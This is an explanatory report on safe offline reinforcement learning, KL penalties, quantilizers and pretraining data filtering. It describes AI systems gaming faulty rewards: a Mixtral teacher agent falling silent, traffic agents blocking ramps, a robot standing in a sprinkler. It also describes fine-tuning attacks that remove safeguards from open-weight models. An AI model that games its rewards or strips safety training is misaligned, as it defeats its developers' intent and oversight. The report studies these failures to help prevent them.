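| Behavior cloning | 0 | 2.7 | 0.71 |
| BCQ-Lag, original data | 0 | 3.2 | 0.78 |
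| FISOR, original data | 5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| BCQ-Lag, OASIS data | 6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on every task with the original data and on none with the generated data, so the improvement came from the data. In one task, generated data less than 2% the size of the original dataset was enough. FISOR also did far better here than on safe-only data, which is expected because these recordings include violations it can learn from.

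OASIS requires someone to label the cost of every recorded step. An agent within the cost limit can still commit some violations, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching zero violations is difficult. Their theorem multiplies errors in the generated data by 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 for a discount factor of 0.99. If each step can cost at most 1, a combined error of 0.01 allows an excess cost of 2. The generated data could also show a loaded robot braking harder than it can, so the warehouse's engineers would have to check the data against the robot's real braking figures.

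### Training the robot and filtering its actions

The designer then trains a pessimistic learner, with a discount factor matched to the length of a trip. For a three-minute trip with ten decisions a second, a factor of 0.9995 means that a penalty at the end counts for 41% of its full value at the start. The trained network may still misjudge unfamiliar states, so the robot also needs protection while it is working.

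A safety filter changes the policy's action just before the robot carries it out, if the action is dangerous. Many filters use a control barrier function B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

rate of change of B + αB ≥ 0

where α is a positive number. B can fall quickly while it is large, but it can't fall any further once it reaches zero. For an empty robot approaching a shelf, the designer can set B to the distance x minus the stopping distance, or B = x − v²/4. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter forbids the robot to accelerate when it is 3 m from the shelf. At 2 m the robot has to brake at 1 m/s², and at 1 m it has to brake fully.

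Writing B by hand is impractical for complicated systems. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train a neural network to represent B, using recordings with labeled safe and unsafe states. The network might mistakenly give an unfamiliar state a high value. To prevent this, they sample random actions from safe states, predict where each would lead, and train the network to give the predicted states lower values. The filter then steers the robot away from both unsafe and unfamiliar states.

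On a task in which an agent navigates from overhead images, two cloned policies reached the goal in 95% of runs without a filter but hit an obstacle in 29%. With the conservative filter, they reached the goal in 90% of runs, and neither hit an obstacle in its 50 runs. When the filter lacked the conservative term, they hit an obstacle in 11% of runs and reached the goal in 73%.

Tabbara and Sibai also tested an earlier kind of filter that learns only from safe recordings and treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. It allowed collisions in 12% of these runs. In a simulated swimming task, it raised the average cost from 1.5 to 5.1 times the limit, whereas the conservative filter lowered it to 0.6. The safe-only filter was sensitive to its settings, which may explain part of the difference. Neither filter has a formal guarantee.

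Filters can also create a problem when their corrections push a robot into states missing from its training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied this with a real robot arm whose policy turned camera images and written instructions into movements. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed but varied the paths, including curved ones and ones shifted left or right. In the best case, the share of trials in which the arm finished its task without a collision rose from 0% to 90%. None of these demonstrations needed an obstacle or an unsafe action. Warehouse operators could likewise drive along both sides of each aisle. Each extra path also gives a policy trained on a wrong reward another option, so safety staff should approve each one.

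### Training on wrong rewards as a test

The designer now needs to know how much the robot's good behavior depends on its reward. Li and colleagues suggest training the same algorithm on the same data with zero, random and negated rewards, then scoring each agent by the true reward. With J* as an estimate of the best possible return, they compute

estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_rand, J_neg), 0)

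Suppose J* is 100 and the three agents score 95, 92 and 90. The worst agent falls short by 10, so the estimate is 100/10 = 10. If the worst agent scores 20 instead, the estimate is 100/80 = 1.25, and if it scores 0, the estimate is 1. If the worst agent reaches J*, the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite.

The ATAC agents that Li and colleagues trained on simulated robots give the following values, with an expert's score of 100 as J*.

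| Dataset | Worst score with a wrong reward | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 91.5 | 11.8 |
| walker2d-medium | 72.7 | 3.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 41.0 | 1.7 |
| hopper-random | 18.4 | 1.2 |

The estimate also depends on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning scored 2.0 on walker2d-medium with zero reward, so its estimate for that dataset is at most 1.02, compared with 3.7 for ATAC. The warehouse therefore has to run the test with the algorithm it plans to use.

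A low estimate doesn't always mean that the robot is unsafe. Hopper-random has the lowest value in the table, but its agents stayed upright far longer than the recorded robots and scored badly mainly because they did little of their task. A designer who cares mainly about people's safety should also count violations under each wrong reward and report the highest count. The warehouse has no reliable reward, so its staff would have to judge the deliveries and violations themselves.

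### What the test can miss

The definition of positive data bias covers the worst reward in a whole class, but the test uses only three. Random rewards are a weak challenge because they mostly average out over a long trip. Suppose a few recordings use a shortcut behind the packing benches, where workers often step back without looking. The three wrong rewards might not lead the robot there, but a reward for short trips would. The designer should therefore also test rewards that would lead the robot toward particular hazards. For example, rewarding the robot for getting close to people would show how close the data allow it to come.

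Averages also hide rare failures. If an agent scores 100 on 99 deliveries and 0 on one in which it hits someone, its average is 99 and the estimated bias is 100. A designer has to count such failures directly, which takes many trials. After n trips without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each combination of dataset, algorithm and reward. If a warehouse robot completed 500 trips without a violation, the true rate could still be 0.6%, or six violations a day at 1,000 trips a day. Showing that violations occur on fewer than one trip in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trips without a violation.

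Only a simulator can supply that many trials, and it reproduces only the conditions its builders thought of. A robot can pass every trial on a dry floor and still slide into someone on a wet one. The test should include each of the changing conditions that the people who run the warehouse know about, such as wet floors near the loading doors or temporary workers before a holiday.

### Widening the data later

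The warehouse's operators will eventually want the robot to use new aisles or faster routes. As Steier notes, a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if they are valuable, so the robot will not gather the missing data by itself. Two methods from 2026 let a robot explore in a controlled way.

In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train a policy to explore the edge of the data and then freeze it. Engineers can test its behavior before release, and any learning from the new recordings happens later, offline. The method needs a function U(s) that gives the uncertainty in each state, and a target uncertainty level at which the robot can still recover. A robot rewarded only for being at this level finds one spot there and stays, so the researchers instead reward movement toward the level from either side and movement along it.

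In a simulated two-dimensional task, the trained robot spent more than 75% of its time near the target level. By the end of training, it made no moves into the unsafe region in any of five runs, and it still reached its goal almost every time. But Roknilamouki and colleagues wrote the formula for U themselves, so the robot always had the exact location of the edge. In a warehouse, a network would have to estimate U, and the theory requires that the estimate never understate the simulator's error. With more than two dimensions, there is also no single direction along the edge, so the robot might keep circling one small part of it. Uncertainty also doesn't measure danger, since a step toward a person can be only slightly unfamiliar and still hurt them.

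*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old, cautious policy as a fallback. Each episode has a cost budget. Before each action, the paper's method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback chooses one. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 5 and the robot has used 2, it can take an action when the estimate is 2.5 but not when it is 3.5.

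Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot stays within its budget in every episode of learning, and they tested the method on real hardware. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe in every environment consistent with the initial data, and that the real environment is one of them. A fallback trained only on dry floors may not meet this condition on a wet floor. The budget limits only the expected cost, so individual violations can still happen. If a violation means hitting a person, the budget has to be close to zero, and the robot will hardly explore.

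The designer should trim new recordings the same way as the old ones, then repeat the wrong-reward test. If the estimated bias falls from 10 to 3, the worst score has dropped from 90 to about 67, so the robot now depends more on its reward. The designer should then leave out the new recordings until someone has checked the reward.

### What safety costs in performance

The loss in reward varies widely between methods and tasks. OASIS lowered BCQ-Lag's average reward from 0.78 to 0.55, though some of the lost reward had come from breaking the rules. In the drone-running task, the reward fell from 0.76 to 0.13. Tabbara and Sibai's filter reduced reward much less, by about 6% in the swimming task.

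Much of what the warehouse gives up for safety is time. A loaded robot at 2 m/s needs 5.5 m between itself and an approaching person. At 1 m/s it stops within half a meter in one second, so it needs only 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 m, but it takes twice as long to get through the aisle. The managers could accept the delay, or keep people out of some aisles so the robot can go faster there. They should also set a minimum delivery rate before testing begins, because a robot that never leaves its charging bay would pass any test that only counts violations.

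## Does staying close to demonstrated behavior restrain an optimizer?

The warehouse robot learned from a fixed set of recordings. Many other systems, including most chatbots, have a second stage of training in which they try things out and receive rewards, so gaps in the original data no longer limit what they experience. Developers often start this stage from a policy learned from demonstrations, called a behavior prior, and penalize the reward-trained policy for departing from it. In chatbots, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prior is a language model trained to predict human text, and the reward often comes from a second model trained on people's judgments of the chatbot's answers.

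Such a penalty is meant to prevent specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system scores well by doing something its designer didn't want. The problem is common in current systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models and finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

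### How the penalty works

The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy π departs from the prior π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over x of π(x) × log(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here x is an action or a complete answer. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does this best is

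π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(R(x) / β) / Z

where R(x) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, the reward alone then decides between two outputs that have the same prior probability.

The delivery robot's operators chose the pavement on 99% of trips and the road on 1%. Suppose a faulty reward gives the road 1 point more than the pavement. With β = 1, the best policy takes the road on 2.7% of trips. With β = 0.2, it takes the road on 60%, and with β = 0.1, on more than 99%. If the prior probability of the road were exactly zero, the robot would never take it, whatever the reward or the value of β.

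### Unlikely actions and impossible ones

A KL penalty rules out any action that has zero probability under the prior. It rarely sets such a hard limit on a text generator, because the neural network normally gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at least a tiny probability. Batch-constrained Q-learning aims for a similar limit by excluding actions unlike those in the logged data.

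Some behavior priors deliberately leave every action available. In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on successful robot-arm recordings from many tasks, without reward labels. The network maps a camera image and a random vector z to an action. For a new task, the agent learns to choose z instead of the action itself. At first it draws z from a standard normal distribution, so it tends to do things that were useful in earlier tasks, such as grasping an object. This lets it learn new tasks on which reinforcement learning from scratch fails completely.

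The mapping from z to actions is invertible, so for every action there is some z that produces it. Singh and colleagues wanted this property so that the agent could still discover new behavior, but it also means that the prior offers little protection once training begins. Suppose z is a single number and a dangerous action requires a z of 5 or more. A random draw is that large about once in 3.5 million tries, but the agent can learn to produce values around 5. If the designer added a KL penalty, moving the center of the distribution from 0 to 5 would incur a penalty of 12.5 nats at each step.

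The cost of an unlikely action is easy to calculate. If the prior gives an action a probability of one in a million and the new policy always takes it, the KL divergence for that step is

log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats

Divergence from the prior adds up over an episode, so a designer can limit the total. A limit of 20 nats allows one such action, with 6.2 nats left over, but not two, unless the first makes the second more likely under the prior. In general, a limit of B nats lets a policy guarantee any outcome whose prior probability is at least e⁻ᴮ, which for 20 nats is about one in 485 million.

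The KL divergence from the prior is much smaller when the policy takes the action only occasionally. It falls to 1.06 nats if the policy takes the action in one episode in ten, and to 0.08 nats at one in a hundred, although the action is then still 10,000 times as likely as under the prior.

### Choosing at random from the best 1%

A quantilizer directly limits this kind of increase. Jessica Taylor proposed the method, and MIRI, the research institute where she worked, summarized it in the announcement *New paper* (2015). The agent ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best 1% of what the demonstrators might do.

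No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = sum over a of π(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum over a of π₀(a) × c(a)

Sampling from the top 1% therefore raises expected harm at most 100-fold. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or what kind of harm to expect.

Taylor also proved that this is the best possible policy with such a guarantee. If the 100-fold limit has to hold for every possible harm, it has to hold for a harm caused by only one action, so no action may become more than 100 times as likely. The policy that gets the most utility within that limit raises the top-ranked actions to their maximum probability and drops the rest.

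This cap is much stricter than a KL budget of the same size. The top-1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of log(100), or 4.6 nats, from its prior, and it takes a one-in-a-million action at most once in 10,000 decisions. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action 38% of the time.

The bound is useful only if the demonstrators' own expected harm is small. If they cause an accident once in a million decisions, a top-1% quantilizer causes at most one in 10,000. If they cause one in 200, the bound allows one in two. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the tradeoff explicit. Suppose the reward may miss some harms but never underrates an action, and let k be the average harm it misses in the demonstrations. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least

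its average measured reward − k/q

If the demonstrations average 10 points, the top 10% average 14, the top 1% average 16, and k = 0.05, then imitation guarantees 9.95, sampling from the top 10% guarantees 13.5, and sampling from the top 1% guarantees only 11. A designer who doesn't know k cannot tell how small to make q, the top fraction sampled. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how lowering q seems to keep improving performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

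Quantilizing loses its advantage if the reward can underrate actions by any amount. Carey proves that if only overrating is limited, either full optimization or plain imitation gives a better guarantee. If neither kind of error is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* applies this to fully general autonomous tasks, where an action's later effects could be extremely good or bad. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks in which doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

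Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. If the agent picks from the top 1% twice, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. Total harm still rises at most 100-fold if each action causes harm separately, but a harm that requires both actions, such as blocking both exits of a building, can become 10,000 times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans restores the 100-fold limit but yields a smaller gain in utility.

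Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks by cloning only the highest-scoring recordings. In one task, a pinball game, a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Standard reinforcement learning exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. They clearly beat plain imitation, which clones all the recordings, in only one task. That task was a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward, where the quantilizer cloned the top 1% of 3,835 recordings. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, which was the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes exact sampling from the best demonstrations, and a network trained on a few of them only approximates that.

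### What an imitator cannot rule out

The prior, which we have so far treated as trustworthy, is in practice a learned imitation of the people we trust. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference between the imitation and those people matters.

Suppose a demonstrator never disables an alarm, but the imitator gives this action a probability of one in a million. Training the imitator reduces KL(demonstrator‖imitator), and this mistake adds only about 0.000001 nats to it. A reward-trained policy that always disables the alarm has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting how far the policy moves from the imitator does not limit how far it moves from the demonstrator.

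In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator has to make mistakes like this. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis about the demonstrator that a computer program could express. It gives each L-bit program an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which favors simple explanations, and updates the weights as it sees more data. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the recordings.
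2. Add an instruction to switch to maximizing reward once some event E happens. If E has never happened, the altered hypothesis fits the recordings exactly as well as the original.
3. If the addition takes D bits, the altered hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻ᴰ of the original's weight, however many recordings there are.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximizing behavior a share of about 2⁻ᴰ. A new policy can adopt that behavior for about 0.69 × D nats.

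An addition of 20 bits would have a share of about one in a million and use 13.9 nats. A real program that searches for high-reward plans would be longer. At 1,000 bits, it would use 693 nats, far more than a budget of 20. But a system that averages only 0.001 nats per action reaches 693 nats after 693,000 actions. The number of nats needed for the switch doesn't depend on how long the system maximizes reward afterward or on how careful the demonstrators were.

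More data helps only by using up new events that are simple to describe. The addition must include the program for E, so D grows as the remaining new events become more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is log₂(log₂ t), which rises only from 4.3 to 5.3 as t goes from a million to a trillion. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

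Replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure, can weaken the restraint. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A 1% limit on it lets a policy do anything 1% of the time, including actions to which the prior gives zero probability.

### A teacher that says nothing

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. In a written conversation of up to 256 tokens, the agent played a teacher and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's replies. Another model scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The prior for the teacher was also Mixtral.

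The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, the usual approach among developers. The penalty was too small to matter once the agent found a rewarding strategy, but when they raised it, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many replies fit in a conversation of empty lines. The first silences were unlikely under the prior and used up most of the budget. After a few of them, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of the budget. The agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

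In comparisons of paired transcripts, a separate language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. Lengthening conversations under the same budget lowered the divergence per token but did not reduce the share of empty messages, and with 20 nats it increased that share. Over 256 tokens, 20 nats is only 0.08 nats per token, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

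They also doubt that the agents stayed equally close to real teachers. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can guarantee an outcome whose prior probability is one in 22,000, and teachers probably ignore a student repeatedly in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. The experiment supports the claim that reward training can exploit simple behavior an imitator hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test whether a catastrophic plan would be simple enough to exploit in the same way.

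### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to make the imitator itself pessimistic. It keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. Suppose one hypothesis gives the pavement 90% and the road 10%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then assigns 60% to the pavement and 10% to the road. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks a person what to do.

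If the set contains the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A policy within 20 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 20 nats of the demonstrator, and it never takes an action the demonstrator would never take. With suitable settings, the true demonstrator stays in the set with high probability if it was among the initial hypotheses.

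One drawback is that people have to remain available to answer the system's requests. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two co-authors shows that the sum over time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so requests become rarer, though possibly slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and mean about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps. Staying close to human behavior also limits how far the system can surpass people.

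A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. If all the networks make the same error, the lowest of their probabilities can still be too high.

### Limiting where a policy goes

Small changes in action can also add up to a large change in outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin, with a reward that puts too much weight on the drug's price. If the program gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step, it stays close to its prior in every decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

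They therefore penalize changes in the visitation distribution d(s, a), the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = the average of d(s, a) / d₀(s, a) − 1

where d₀ is the visitation distribution of the prior and the average is over what the new policy does. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows slowly as behavior becomes more unusual. If a policy spends 1% of its time on something that took up a millionth of the prior's time, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.08, but χ² is about 100. A concentrability coefficient is the largest value of such a ratio, and a top-1% quantilizer caps it at 100 for a single decision.

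Laidlaw and colleagues call the available reward a proxy for the true one if the two have a positive correlation r over the prior's behavior. Measure each policy's gain over the prior in standard deviations of the reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. With χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. There is also a proof that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee of this kind.

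They compared penalties in five settings. In traffic control, a few automated cars earned reward for high average speed, and without a penalty they blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. In a simulated pandemic, the reward for choosing lockdown levels left out the political downsides. The third setting was the insulin program. In a small grid world, a robot watering tomatoes also earned reward for standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant appear watered. The fifth was a chatbot trained on a small reward model and scored by a larger one. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

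| Setting | Prior | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visitation | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

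Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its prior. Penalizing divergence from the prior's action probabilities prevented the worst outcomes but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin settings. Penalizing divergence in visitation improved on the prior in every setting, and for insulin the results were close to those from training on the true reward. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the small gain there came from using χ² instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the approaches to diverge for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

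These results use the penalty strength that worked best by the true reward, and a designer with only a faulty reward could not identify that strength. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, though, so a poor guess would matter less. The guarantee also concerns average reward, which a rare disaster may hardly change.

Limiting visitation doesn't by itself solve the problem of an unreliable imitator. If d₀ comes from running the imitator, it includes any behavior to which the imitator wrongly gives some probability. In practice, a second network estimates the ratio by learning to tell the two policies' behavior apart. A designer could train that network on the demonstrators' recordings instead of the imitator's output, so that the new policy is compared with what people did. The estimate would then be least reliable for behavior that appears in neither the recordings nor the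 new policy's trials.

### When a few errors are enormous

Whether a KL penalty works also depends on how likely very large reward errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls off more slowly than exponentially.

Suppose the prior produces an output overrated by at least t points with probability 1/t². A new policy behaves normally except that it produces such outputs with probability 10/t, which raises its average reward by about 10 points. When t = 1,000, it does this 1% of the time and the KL penalty is 0.08 nats. When t = 1,000,000, it does this once in 100,000 outputs and the penalty is only 0.00015 nats, but the gain is still about 10 points. Increasing t further makes the penalty arbitrarily small, while the measured reward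 stays high and the true quality doesn't improve.

If the probability of an error of size t falls as e⁻ᵗ instead, the same trick takes about 10 nats for t = 1,000, and larger errors don't reduce that amount. When errors are light-tailed like this and unrelated to true quality, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

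They note that the weakness also affects KL penalties on visitation. A χ² penalty does better because the policy can't make it vanish by choosing rarer and larger errors. In the heavy-tailed example, the penalty is about 100 for both values of t. More generally, an error with standard deviation σ can add at most σ × √χ² to the average reward, which limits the gain whenever σ is finite.

Kwa and colleagues found that the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from one of the models, but using the best of these 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely with such models but could occur with future rewards. It cannot occur if the reward has a fixed maximum. But the silent teacher's reward had a fixed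 maximum and was still gamed, so light tails do not prevent ordinary gaming.

### Replacing or relaxing the penalty

A reward model can also be trained to be pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary reward model for text summaries. For each text, the method samples 64 summaries from a prior policy and picks the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to the score of a reference summary, while still fitting the recorded human preferences. This tends to lower high scores that the preference data don't support.

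The table shows how often a judge, itself a language model, preferred the trained policy's summary to one written by a person.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

Removing the penalty on distance from the prior ruined the summaries under the ordinary reward but improved them under the pessimistic reward, even though the policy ended up 114 nats from the prior. Distance from the prior is therefore a poor measure of harm, and penalizing it can exclude good policies. But the best result, 40.8%, is barely above the ordinary method's 40.2%, and the experiments used a small model with a billion parameters.

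As a safety measure, the method shares a weakness with the KL penalty. It can miss overrated answers that the prior rarely gives, because it corrects only those that appear among its samples. With 64 samples per text, an answer that the prior gives one time in a million would appear for about one text in 16,000. Later training could make that answer common once nothing holds the policy near the prior.

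He et al. keep the KL penalty but apply it only where they distrust the reward. They trained an image generator to write legible text. Without a penalty, text accuracy rose from 58% to 92%, but a separate score for image quality fell from 9.7 to 8.3. With a uniform KL penalty, quality was 9.9, but accuracy reached only 86% after the same amount of training. Their method, GARDO, penalizes only the images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do, about 10% of them. It reached 92% accuracy with a quality of 9.75. In a second task, on arranging objects correctly, GARDO matched the accuracy of unpenalized training, but quality fell slightly below that of the original model.

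GARDO also replaces the prior with a copy of the current policy whenever the two have drifted too far apart. This helps the policy learn tasks the original model could hardly do, such as drawing exactly ten objects, where accuracy rose from 1% to 38%. A designer who relies on the demonstrations for safety should avoid such resets. Each one lets the policy move just as far again from the new copy, and after enough of them the penalty keeps the policy close only to its own recent behavior.

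## Does filtering pretraining text prevent dangerous skills?

Penalizing departures from a behavior prior does not remove knowledge the prior already contains. If a chatbot learned something dangerous from its original text, that knowledge remains after reward training, and the penalty only affects how readily the chatbot uses it. Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out from the start. Language models learn most of what they know during pretraining, when they are trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen documents or tokens before this training begins. The goal is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, like the robot that has never seen the code for the gate.

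Pretraining is a form of behavior cloning. Unlike pessimistic training for a robot, it doesn't teach the model to avoid what was missing from its data. If someone asks about a missing subject, the model guesses, so filtering protects only by keeping the model ignorant of that subject.

### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a complete four-step filter and what it removed. They wanted models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used related biology that is harmless in itself, starting from research papers that experts had already sorted into this category or general biology.

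1. A language model reads 15,231 papers on the unwanted subject and lists technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. Further checks drop terms that are also common in general biology, which leaves 6,178.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contain too few of them to raise suspicion and go straight into the training set.
3. A classifier, which is a small neural network trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest in chunks. It gives each chunk a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to concern the unwanted subject.
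4. The filter deletes every document that has a chunk scoring above a chosen threshold.

All of this added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

A filter can miss unwanted text or delete harmless text, and reducing one error usually increases the other. O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list on about 30,000 labeled documents, about a third of them on the unwanted subject. The list caught 98% of those, missing about 190. It also flagged about 13,500 documents on other subjects, more than half of everything it flagged.

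The classifier's threshold sets the balance between missing dangerous text and removing harmless text. In the last part of the training data, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2% of documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5%. Deleting everything the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier, removed 9.4%. O'Brien and colleagues preferred the stricter settings because they considered missed text the worse error.

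The main training set had about 410 million documents, and the keyword list alone removed 34.5 million of them (8.4%). The classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 3.9 million, so by that standard almost nine in ten of the keyword list's deletions were unnecessary. Even a strict filter lets many documents on the subject through. If 1% of the 410 million documents concerned the subject and the filter missed 2% of those, about 80,000 would remain.

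### What the filtered models did not know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion included extra scientific text. They used unfiltered text for one model and applied the strong filter, which deletes everything the keyword list flags, to the text for another.

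The researchers measured knowledge of the unwanted subject with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four answers each. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
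|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Unwanted subject, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | – |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when it rated answers separately. On the multiple-choice test, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that lead may come from general tricks for choosing between options. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The strong filter lowered the average score on general tests by half a point, but a model whose final training stage used both the classifier and the keyword list scored 57.9%, better than the unfiltered model.

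The unfiltered model was weak on the subject. The researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the original questions, then spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. We therefore can't tell from the results how much filtering would reduce the skill of a model that would otherwise have been an expert.

To fill the gap left by filtering, O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the papers on the unwanted subject with wrong information, and they added the results to the last stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the test questions.

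### Supplying the missing information later

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. After release, the developer can't monitor how people use the model or recall the copies. The obvious attack is to fine-tune the model on the subject the developer filtered out.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models this way, with 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these later safeguards, trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had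 no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. This is probably because later safeguards mostly hide knowledge that is still in the network, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

This is still a modest amount of fine-tuning. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since producing the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000.

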